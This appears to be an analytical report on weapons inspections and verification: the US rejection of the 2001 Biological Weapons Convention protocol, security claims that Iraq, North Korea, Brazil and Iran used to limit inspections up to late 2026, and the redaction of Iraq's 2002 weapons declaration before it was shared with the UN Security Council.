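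Some former Clinton administration officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out all three projects at once. The omissions also did damage beyond the American case, because an omission, like a refusal, is weaker evidence of cheating when honest states do the same. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. A cheating state caught with an undeclared laboratory could now point to an American precedent.

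### Why the United States rejected inspections

Negotiators had been trying since 1995 to add inspections to the convention. The 2001 draft protocol would have required states to declare their biodefence sites and the biotechnology facilities they could most easily turn to weapons work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, and parties could have asked for clarification of doubtful declarations. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported the text as the basis for an agreement.

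On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept it, even with changes. His speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), made three main arguments:

- **Inspections would not catch cheats.** Chemical weapons need certain ingredients that only a limited number of recognisable plants make, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would see a random few of an almost random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.
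- **They would expose biodefence.** The United States had the largest declared programme and so the most to lose. Declarations broad enough to cover all such work would put too much sensitive information at risk, while narrower ones would leave cheats room to hide.
- **They would expose business secrets.** A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. Companies would have to cover up so much that they would look suspicious, and a rival could then make accusations that they could refute only by giving away secrets.

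The first argument is hard to dismiss. Kelly, who wanted proper verification, doubted that any procedure devised by 2002 could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. But a protocol could have been useful without catching a determined cheat. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) replied that other states would generally be reassured if governments routinely declared the location and general nature of their defensive work. If the same facts leaked, they could instead encourage officials elsewhere who wanted to start provocative or prohibited programmes. This also answers much of the biodefence argument, because a location and a general description need not reveal a list of weaknesses.

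Russian visits to two companies in 1994 gave some evidence about the risk to business secrets. In February, the drug company Pfizer let Russian teams into two of its sites only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly judged that the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to harm commercial interests. In March, the British company Evans Medical handled the Russians' requests easily with the help of government advisers. Two companies are a small sample, and the American industry drew the opposite lesson from Pfizer's experience. Kelly considers the industry's hostility one cause of the American rejection.

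Secret projects may have been another reason the administration rejected the protocol. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such work secret was a significant factor. Clarke denied it ("Absolutely not") but, in the same answer, listed the exposure of biodefence capabilities among the administration's concerns. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, notes that government officials had known since May that the newspaper story was coming. But other delegations weighed Mahley's argument about biodefence in July without knowing about the three projects.

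Mahley also admitted that other countries could in theory abuse the conditions the United States wanted in order to get the protocol through the Senate. He thought this acceptable because abuse would be "obvious to any objective observer". The visits to Russia gave little reason for such confidence. Experienced specialists, guided by a defector's information, had visited Soviet weapons laboratories and still left without conclusive proof.

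The text might have failed even with American support, since some delegations wanted to remove protection for business secrets and others wanted to abolish export controls. In December 2001, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference then adjourned for almost a year.

### Negotiations since 2022

The parties did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its subjects include the annual declarations and compliance. Its chair circulated a first full draft of its report in July 2025. The group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and in August 2026 the United States questioned the use of "legally-binding"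 in the passages on verification.

By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on a section on the declarations and almost all the passages on compliance and verification. They had accepted 93.5% of the draft formally or informally, but all of this is provisional until they adopt the complete report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warning that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. The verification passages set out what future talks might cover, so adopting them would not by itself create an inspectorate for the convention.

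## How have security claims been used to limit inspections?

A state that wants to keep treaty inspectors out of a building has to give a reason, usually national security. Iraq, North Korea, Brazil and Iran have all cited it. Most of their claims concerned military secrecy or physical danger rather than information hazards in the strict sense, but as with information hazards, outsiders had to judge claims they could not check.

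### Iraq, 1991–1998

Iraq owed inspectors more access than any treaty party did. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons work. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. In August, the Council demanded in resolution 707 that Iraq allow "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see.

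Iraq's first refusals hid real weapons work. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots at inspectors photographing a convoy of trucks that carried equipment for enriching uranium. In September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents on the nuclear programme. Iraqi officials accused the team's leader, David Kay, of working for American intelligence.

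Iraq also lied about its biological weapons until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would say, the government admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It then led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents.

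After that, UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself. It suspected the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard of moving documents and equipment around, and both also protected Saddam. An inspector who worked out how they hid documents would also learn a good deal about how they hid Saddam. From then on, it was hard to look for weapons without collecting information that would help someone kill him.

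In the spring of 1996 Iraq repeatedly delayed or blocked teams at sites belonging to these forces, saying the sites were sensitive for national security. That June, UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, negotiated special procedures. When a team arrived at a site that Iraq called sensitive, Iraq was to stop all movement there and send a senior official, and then only four inspectors would go in. The procedures were meant to protect Iraq's legitimate security interest while limiting its use as an excuse. But they also left the team waiting at the gate, relying on Iraqi guards to enforce the freeze on movement. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one site filmed people inside the site burning papers and tipping the ash into a river.

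Later that year Iraq claimed that "presidential" sites were off limits altogether. The United States threatened to bomb Iraq, and in February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum covering eight such sites, which contained more than a thousand buildings. Iraq accepted unrestricted access in principle. In return, senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity".

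The inspectors toured all eight sites in late March and early April and found no weapons. The buildings were largely empty, and those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the buildings because they expected an American attack. That was plausible given the threats in February, but anyone hiding files would have said the same, and Iraq had had over a month since the memorandum to remove them. The visits therefore revealed almost nothing about what the palaces had held when Iraq closed them to inspectors.

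### Spying through the UN inspectors

Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies. UNSCOM borrowed its staff from governments and relied on them for intelligence, so it could not rule this out. In March 1999 the Washington Post's Barton Gellman reported that American agencies had hidden listening equipment in a system that UNSCOM used to relay video from cameras at Iraqi factories. He reported that they used the equipment for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM.

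UNSCOM also ran its own eavesdropping operation. From 1996, some inspectors carried radio scanners to hear Iraqi guards giving orders to move things when a team approached. The recordings served the UN's purpose, but they also contained a lot of information about Saddam's guards, and UNSCOM needed American, British and Israeli help to interpret them. American officials said they had supported UNSCOM's work and denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government.

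Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in stages, beginning in August 1998. In December, UNSCOM reported that it could not do its job and withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included barracks and headquarters of the forces that guarded Saddam. After the bombing, Iraq's claim that inspections would help its enemies attack it no longer seemed far-fetched, although it is not public how much of the target list came from inspections.

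The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found in its 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also judged that Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons programme by 1996, when UNSCOM supervised the demolition of the main germ factory. So the palaces that Iraq closed to inspectors in 1997 were very unlikely to have contained weapons. As Coe and Vaynman argued, fear for the regime explains those refusals better than hidden weapons do.

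But Iraq still had things to hide. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run its centrifuge programme, kept key parts and drawings buried in his garden until 2003. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi records, described the government's position as a "cheater's dilemma" in a 2020 article of that name, because telling the truth meant exposing earlier lies and risking further punishment. In the early years the secrecy protected both weapons work and the regime, but by 1998 it protected mainly the regime and some embarrassing remnants. Inspectors could not tell when this changed, because Iraq gave much the same reasons throughout.

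### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's secrecy claim was easier to test because the inspectors had physical evidence that conflicted with its declaration. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which came into force in April 1992, required it to declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check that the declaration was correct and complete. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, compared with the several kilograms needed for a bomb, and said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990.

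Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon and had the dust analysed. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 about every 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel also removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several runs between 1989 and 1991 rather than one. The plutonium in the waste also did not match what North Korea had presented as the product, which suggested that there was more waste and more plutonium somewhere.

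Waste from the reprocessing plant could have shown how much more plutonium North Korea had separated than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near the plant that looked like waste stores. One was an older site that North Korea had covered with soil and trees. The other was a building whose lower floor was visible in photographs taken during construction but was later covered by a bank of earth. Inspectors who visited this building in 1992 saw only the upper floor. Their hosts said the building was a military workshop and had no basement.

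In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. Special inspections let the agency go beyond declared locations. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had no connection to nuclear work. The agency showed the photographs to its board of governors, the group of member states that oversees it, and the board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited a large American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of acting for the United States.

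Both complaints had some basis. The exercise was real, and the photographs came from a government that was technically still at war with North Korea. But neither complaint explained the americium, which the inspectors had measured in samples from a plant that North Korea had opened to them. North Korea could also have disproved the American reading of the photographs by letting a few inspectors into a basement. And using a government's photographs to decide where to look is different from letting that government hide its equipment in the inspectors' baggage, as the Post described in Iraq.

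In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States accepted a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production and put off the question of past production until much of a promised power station was complete. The arrangement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection, so what the two sites contained is still unproven. The samples, the disguised construction and the later bomb make it by far most likely that they held waste from undeclared plutonium production.

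### Brazil, 2004

Brazil also hid equipment from the IAEA, but was willing to negotiate over how much. It was about to start a plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium for its power stations. Enrichment plants feed uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 that reactors and bombs need. Brazil's agreement with the IAEA, Argentina and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate required it to show that the plant was making only what Brazil declared.

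Brazil covered the centrifuges with panels and refused to remove them. It said its navy had developed an unusually efficient design and that inspectors might leak the details. It would let them measure the uranium going in and coming out and take samples around the machines. The agency wanted to see more, because an operator can rearrange the pipes between centrifuges to enrich uranium to a higher level than it has declared.

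Brazil invited suspicion because its armed forces had run a secret nuclear programme until about 1990 and it had not accepted the Additional Protocol. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* in October 2004, Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin warned that Resende could be used to make enough uranium for several warheads a year. They also suggested that the panels might be hiding the origin of the design, which might include technology from Urenco, the European enrichment company. In that case, the stated reason for the panels would be a pretext for covering up an illicit purchase rather than a bomb.

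Brazil and the IAEA settled in November 2004. Brazil changed the panels so that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves. This worked because inspectors can tell from the pipes what a plant is set up to produce, without seeing the valuable design inside the casing. The plant opened in 2006, and the IAEA has not reported any diversion of material from it. Nobody has publicly established where the design came from.

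Brazil's claim was also the closest of the four to a true hazard claim, because a good centrifuge design would help any country that wanted a bomb. But Brazil spoke mainly about protecting its technology from competitors, which is the weaker reason for withholding it from vetted inspectors.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the hardest case because foreign air forces have bombed the sites it will not open. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to report its nuclear material, describe its facilities and give inspectors access to check both.

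On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached this agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several locations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their own safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so the first interruption did not result from a refusal by Iran.

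In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran let inspectors back into sites that the bombing had spared but refused access to the damaged ones. In November, the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded by ending the agreement. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency report from before the vote, which found that Iran had not yet taken any steps to carry out the agreement.

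The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have been only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. A confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026 sets out what the agency can no longer verify:

- **The uranium.** The agency's figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% is 440.9 kg. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, and the remaining step is short. The director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).
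- **The Isfahan plant.** The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe that it is in a tunnel network that the bombing targeted, Al-Monitor reports, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown.

The figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate of the uranium present on 13 June 2025, when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. Nobody outside Iran can say how much survived or where it is now. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, so by November 2026 the agency had missed about 17 checks.

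#### Iran's argument

A few months after the first attacks, Iran's ambassador to the agency said in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) that the attackers were openly threatening to return, that the damaged sites were probably contaminated inside, and that it was "neither safe nor feasible" to send Iranian staff there. He added that nobody had attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material on this scale before, so there was no precedent for inspecting them afterwards.

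The attackers did return three months later, which shows that the threat was real, though not that Iran was right to refuse. In its November 2026 letter, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further strikes on its nuclear facilities.

The argument about leaks is that inspectors could pass on what they learn. An attacker could use an inspection report on a bombed site as a damage assessment, to learn which halls survived and where the uranium is, and to decide whether to bomb again. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, so anyone who has been inside the tunnels would have information to sell. Iran cited this offer when it asked the agency to protect the confidentiality of its work.

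Iran's foreign ministry also complains that the agency's reports reach Western media before their release, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Iran is clearly right on this narrow point, since Reuters and the Associated Press both quoted the confidential November report on the day the agency circulated it. But the harm from such leaks is easy to overstate. Journalists had the June 2026 report on 4 June, and the board lifted the restrictions on it on 10 June, so the leak revealed its contents only six days early. Reports sent to 35 governments are also much easier to leak than inspectors' working notes. Iran has a better argument about the notes, but the public evidence of leaks concerns the reports.

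#### The agency's reply

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" but says that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi, whose agency has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities, told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation".

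The agency has also proposed ways to avoid the danger. The Cairo agreement took account of Iran's security concerns. In February 2026 the agency proposed to examine the design of the Isfahan plant either at the site or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. In November it suggested "technical and gradual measures". Iran also owes a written report on the damaged facilities and their uranium, and it could send that report without anyone entering a contaminated tunnel.

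Danger to staff can't explain Iran's failure to send that report or to accept a meeting in Tehran. Fear of another attack might, since a report on where the uranium is would be as useful to an attacker as an inspection. So these offers are not safe enough for Iran that refusing them would be strong evidence of cheating. But if contamination and staff safety cannot justify withholding a written report, Iran's case depends entirely on the claim that the agency would leak the report's contents or that governments on its board would misuse them.

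#### Does the refusal follow the danger?

The record only partly fits the idea that fear of attack is Iran's sole reason for secrecy. If it were, we would expect Iran to be most secretive where disclosure would add most to the danger, and to have been more open before the bombing.

Iran's conduct in late 2025 is consistent with a genuine security concern. Inspectors were carrying out checks at many of the undamaged facilities by November, according to the IAEA (2025). But most of the sensitive uranium was at the damaged sites, so a state hiding the uranium would also have kept inspectors out of those sites.

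Bushehr is harder to reconcile with Iran's security claim. Iran reported four attacks on the site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors visited on 1–3 June and again in September, so Iran can evidently receive them at a recently attacked site. Over the same months it gave them no access to ten other declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had left undamaged. Iran may have treated Bushehr differently because its location and contents, a power reactor running on Russian fuel, are already well known, so a visit would reveal nothing new to an attacker. But that explanation is less convincing for several of the other ten, which are small research installations that the agency had inspected only months earlier.

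The older refusals are even harder to attribute to the bombing. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the agency has not been inside its centrifuge workshops since then. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new facilities, which the agency says Iran is legally required to give. The dispute over undeclared material goes back to at least 2019. Iran had enemies then too, but it was withholding information long before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

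In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It also saw work at the bombed enrichment plants, but could not confirm the purpose without access, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Lorries at a tunnel could be bringing in material to seal it against another attack or taking uranium to a secret plant.

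#### Where the dispute stands

The dispute briefly seemed close to a solution in June 2026. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) described inspections as a key part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran. IAEA chief Grossi said the deal gave his inspectors access, but Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in.

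In August, Iran's atomic energy chief set a new condition for inspections of attacked nuclear sites, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The IAEA would first have to establish an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime. Such a protocol could be useful, since none exists, but Iran could also delay inspections for as long as it chose to keep negotiating the terms.

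In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, although China and Russia can veto any sanctions there. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, they cited Grossi's view that no technical reason now prevents access. Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Two of the four governments demanding access could not easily claim to be neutral about what inspectors might find. The United States had bombed the sites, and Germany's chancellor, as Najafi reminded the board, had said that Israel was doing "dirty work" for all of them.

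### Which claims were pretexts?

The table applies the test for pretext to the four countries, with Iraq divided at Hussein Kamel's defection.

| Case | Was the danger real? | Was it the reason? | Did a government spy through the inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–95 | Yes | Partly; Iraq was also hiding weapons work | Iraq said so |
| Iraq, 1996–98 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, according to the Washington Post |
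| North Korea | Doubtful | Probably not | No good evidence |
| Brazil | Yes | Probably | No good evidence |
| Iran since June 2025 | Yes | Unknown; probably in part | No public proof, but reports leak |

North Korea's security claim is the clearest example of a pretext. If the two sites held nuclear waste, there was no separate military secret for inspectors to discover. The main reason for doubt is that nobody has checked what the sites held.

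Iraq faced a real danger and also had a motive to conceal, and the same guards served both purposes. This is why the special procedures of 1996 and 1998 did so little. They limited how many inspectors went in and who accompanied them, but Iraq feared what inspectors would learn and pass on, and four inspectors can report nearly as much as forty. The UN never made a credible promise that findings would not reach American planners, which would have addressed that fear, and after the Post's report it's hard to see how it could have.

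The spying also made later refusals harder to interpret. Accusing inspectors of spying had previously sounded like an excuse, but now any state could cite a documented example, whether or not it had something to hide. Iran's warning about the $20 million reward is more credible because of what happened in Iraq, although UNSCOM was a different body and nothing comparable has become public about the IAEA's work in Iran.

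Of the three states, Brazil's conduct seems to fit its stated reason for secrecy best. It hid one component, offered measurements in its place and moved the panels when the agency explained what it needed to see. North Korea offered nothing that could resolve the question about its plutonium, and left the treaty when pressed. Iran falls between them. It has let inspectors into some places and proposed conditions for others, but its conditions have changed, and it has not offered any substitute that would account for the uranium. Iran would need to keep the uranium's location secret whether it is protecting the stock from bombing, keeping open the option of a weapon, or both.

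## Who decided what was cut from Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration?

In December 2002, UN inspectors removed parts of Iraq's weapons declaration before passing it to the ten elected members of the Security Council. The five permanent members, who had the full text, advised the inspectors on what to cut.

Every Council member had a reason to read the declaration closely, because the Council was supposed to assess any breach by Iraq. In resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, the Council had demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons programmes. False statements or omissions would count towards a "material breach", a term the United States could use to justify an invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors Try to Fill Gaps in Iraqi Declaration*.

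### How the Council reversed itself

By 29 November, before Iraq had delivered the declaration, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei had suggested that the nuclear part would probably be useful to other countries seeking weapons and should not go to the whole Council. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, notes that resolution 1441 required Iraq to give the declaration to the Council as well as the inspectors.

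On Friday 6 December the Council agreed to a version of this plan. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, would hold the Council's copy, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA would remove the sensitive material before any member saw the text. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told reporters that no government on the Council should have anything the others lacked, and that he would have to report the criteria for any cuts, according to UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it*.

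The agreement lasted two days. Preston (2002), of the New York Times, reported that the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, decided late that Friday not to wait the seven to ten days that screening would take. Colombia held the Council's presidency that month, so Powell telephoned Colombian officials over the weekend. He had returned from Colombia days earlier, after announcing major increases in American military aid. A Colombian diplomat acknowledged that his government had made a "political decision" to go along with Washington, though Preston does not report that anyone tied the aid to the request.

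Iraq handed over the declaration in Baghdad on Saturday 7 December, and it reached New York on Sunday evening. *Letter dated 20 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Colombia* (Giraldo, 2003) records that the Council's president gave immediate access that night to members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation". In practice, these were the five permanent members. American diplomats sent the Council's copy to Washington on Monday morning. *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report* (Rizvi, 2002) reports that Britain and France had duplicates that day, and that Russia and China received theirs on Tuesday.

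The ten elected members collected their edited copies late on Tuesday 17 December. They had the text for about 36 hours, by the British ambassador's estimate in the Iraq Inquiry, before the Council met to discuss the declaration on the 19th. The permanent members had received their copies nine or ten days before the meeting, and British intelligence had already written an assessment of the declaration.

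### Why the page counts differ

The editors probably cut much less of the declaration than news reports suggested. The reports gave the impression that three-quarters of it was gone, because the text shrank from 12,000 pages to 3,000.

Iraq delivered 11,807 pages and 352 pages of supplements, a total of 12,159, according to the Los Angeles Times. UNMOVIC handed out about 3,500 pages of the edited version, covering chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA handed out a separate nuclear part of about 2,000 pages, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. RFE/RL's (2002) figure of 3,000 pages seems to be a rougher count of UNMOVIC's part alone.

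| Part | Full text (pages) | Edited copy (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2,100 to 2,400 | About 2,000 |
| Chemical, biological and missile | About 10,000 | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Total | 12,159 | 5,000 to 5,500 |

That still leaves more than 6,000 pages missing from UNMOVIC's part. Most of them were probably supporting documents. Blix said on 10 December that the "main part" ran to about 3,000 pages and that he planned to share this part by the following Monday, according to a transcript in Scoop's *Initial analysis of Iraqi declaration next week* (2002). The missile figures fit this explanation. The full declaration had about 7,000 pages on missiles, according to the Iraq Inquiry, while a diplomat described the edited missile section as 709 pages long, a difference that alone would account for nearly all the missing pages.

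So the page counts are a poor measure of how much the editors cut as dangerous. They also don't include any passages that editors blacked out on pages they kept.

### What the editors were looking for

In a letter that came with the declaration, Iraq's own foreign minister, Naji Sabri, warned the Council that publishing the details "entails risk", especially those on research and on techniques for producing agents and weapons. His warning applied only to publication, and Iraq gave the inspectors the full text.

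Blix said his staff were looking for "cookbooks" for proliferation and had already found some. He had asked the permanent members to advise him on sensitive passages by Friday 13 December. How much of their advice he took is not public.

The IAEA was more specific. It told the Council on 19 December that its cuts included three kinds of material:

- information about weapons technology, or about the processes for making a nuclear weapon;
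- descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop that technology, or sensitive equipment for producing fissile material;
- anything that would give a reader a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a "guide" to where to buy it.

The second category was probably the elected members' greatest loss, because it was also evidence. The IAEA described its editing as "minimal consistent with the principle that proliferation sensitive information should not be released", but an editor with a broad idea of what is sensitive could cut a great deal and still call it minimal. The page counts partly support the agency's description, as the nuclear part lost at most about 400 pages. But a proper check required both the full and edited versions, which the permanent members had.

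ElBaradei explained his criteria at the meeting on 19 December. Blix had promised to do the same, but his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002) discusses the declaration at length without giving any criteria for UNMOVIC's cuts. He said his assessment of what Iraq had declared was only provisional because his analysts had spent the whole week preparing the edited version.

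### The names of suppliers

The most contested cuts were of names rather than instructions for making weapons. The editors blacked out the names of foreign companies that Iraq had listed as suppliers to its weapons programmes, along with those of foreign individuals and some Iraqis. They seem to have worked in a hurry. A diplomat who saw the result told Dawn that some West German and Swiss company names were still legible in the missile section.

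Blix's main reason was that inspectors needed the companies' help. UNSCOM had learned about Iraq's purchases by questioning suppliers, and he thought none would talk again if the UN published their names. He added that some had exported legally without knowing where their goods would end up. In the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, his spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, gave the example of a firm that thought it was selling a fermenter to a beer company.

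The first reason protects a source and the second protects a reputation, so neither is an information hazard in the strict sense. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, gave a reason that does qualify. He said that names and descriptions of the technology could give other countries a "road map" to equipment with both civilian and military uses. The IAEA's ban on purchasing guides rests on the same idea.

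Council members also had a less respectable reason for withholding the list of companies. They worried that it would embarrass their own firms, and suspected that Iraq had named prestigious ones on purpose. Bazzi (2002), in *List Includes US Firms That Aided Iraqis*, reports that Susan Wright, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thought firms from all five permanent members were probably on it.

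The list of foreign suppliers leaked despite the cuts. On 17 December, the day the elected members collected their censored copies, the Berlin newspaper Die Tageszeitung reported that it had seen the original. It counted 150 foreign companies, including 80 German, 24 American and 10 French, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. The list also included Chinese, Swiss and British firms. British officials said it appeared to be accurate. The supplies went back to about 1975, and some support for Iraq's conventional arms had reportedly continued until 2001. The Independent did not know who had leaked the list but thought Iraq might have done so to embarrass the United States and its allies.

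The leak confirmed that at least three of the permanent members had an awkward interest in the cuts, but it did not show that Blix's reason was a pretext. UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had adopted the same rule in the 1990s, and UNSCOM had used suppliers as sources. The rule also protected Germany, which had no permanent seat and had far more companies on the list than any other country. Most likely, the inspectors meant what they said and several governments were glad of the cuts.

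Blix's reason still does not explain the unequal distribution well. If a company had reason to fear liability, its own government was the most likely to pursue it, and the American, French and Chinese governments all received the names.

### The case for and against unequal access

Syria objected most strongly. It dissociated itself from the president's decision on 9 December. Its deputy ambassador, Fayssal Mekdad, collected the edited copy on 17 December and called the arrangement "unacceptable discrimination". According to Dawn, Syria sent the pages back the next day and announced that it would not be party to conclusions about a declaration it had not seen in full.

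Others made the same complaint, mostly more quietly. Norway's foreign minister objected to being treated as a "second-class country", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). At the UN Security Council's *4677th meeting* (2002), on 20 December, Cameroon's representative said that members were often tempted to treat agreement among five as agreement among fifteen. Mekdad asked the Council to correct its "error" and said that many members had asked for the full text. The British ambassador, reporting privately on the previous day's meeting, likewise wrote that some elected members were insisting on seeing the uncut version.

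The permanent members had a good argument for withholding the nuclear part of the declaration from the ten elected members. The permanent members already had nuclear weapons, while the elected members had all signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without them, which restricted their access to weapons data.

But more than three-quarters of the declaration was about missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons give the five permanent members no special status, and having nuclear weapons does not make a government safer to trust with instructions for making nerve agents. The Council also did not base access on how well members kept secrets. Russia received the full declaration, although the Los Angeles Times reported a belief that it had given Iraq intelligence about the earlier inspections.

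Sharing Iraq's production methods with at least one of the ten elected members, Syria, was a real danger. Syria had a chemical weapons programme, which it declared in 2013 when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Withholding the methods from Syria was sensible, whatever other motives the permanent members had. It is much harder to see a danger in sharing them with Ireland or Norway.

### Who could check the editors?

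The method was in one respect better than letting a state censor its own declaration, because the editors worked for international bodies, had the full text, and had no weapons programme of their own to hide. They also kept the deleted passages in confidential files, so the Council could have reversed a cut. Iraq accused the United States of taking the document to distort it, but UNMOVIC and the IAEA had received their own copies from Iraq, so any tampering would have been easy to detect.

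The ten elected members, however, had no way to challenge a cut. Neither of the Council's two decisions set up an appeal or let someone the members trusted read the deleted passages for them. Only the five governments that had advised on the cuts could object to a particular one, and some of those governments had companies to protect.

The cuts mattered because the Council was looking for omissions. One diplomat complained to Dawn that the gaps in the declaration seemed to have been made by UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the permanent members, "not by Iraq". Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, working from the full text, noted in *An initial assessment of Iraqs WMD declaration* (2002) that Iraq's list of chemical sites was incomplete, because the nuclear section described chemical work at another site, Ibn Sina. An elected member who found a similar gap would first have had to ask whether Iraq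 or an editor had made it.

The deleted recipes probably made little difference to the main dispute. Both inspectorates found little new in the weapons sections, and Blix said that most questions were still open because Iraq had not supplied supporting evidence. The missing supporting documents may have been a greater loss, because without them the ten elected Council members had to take Blix's word about the lack of evidence.

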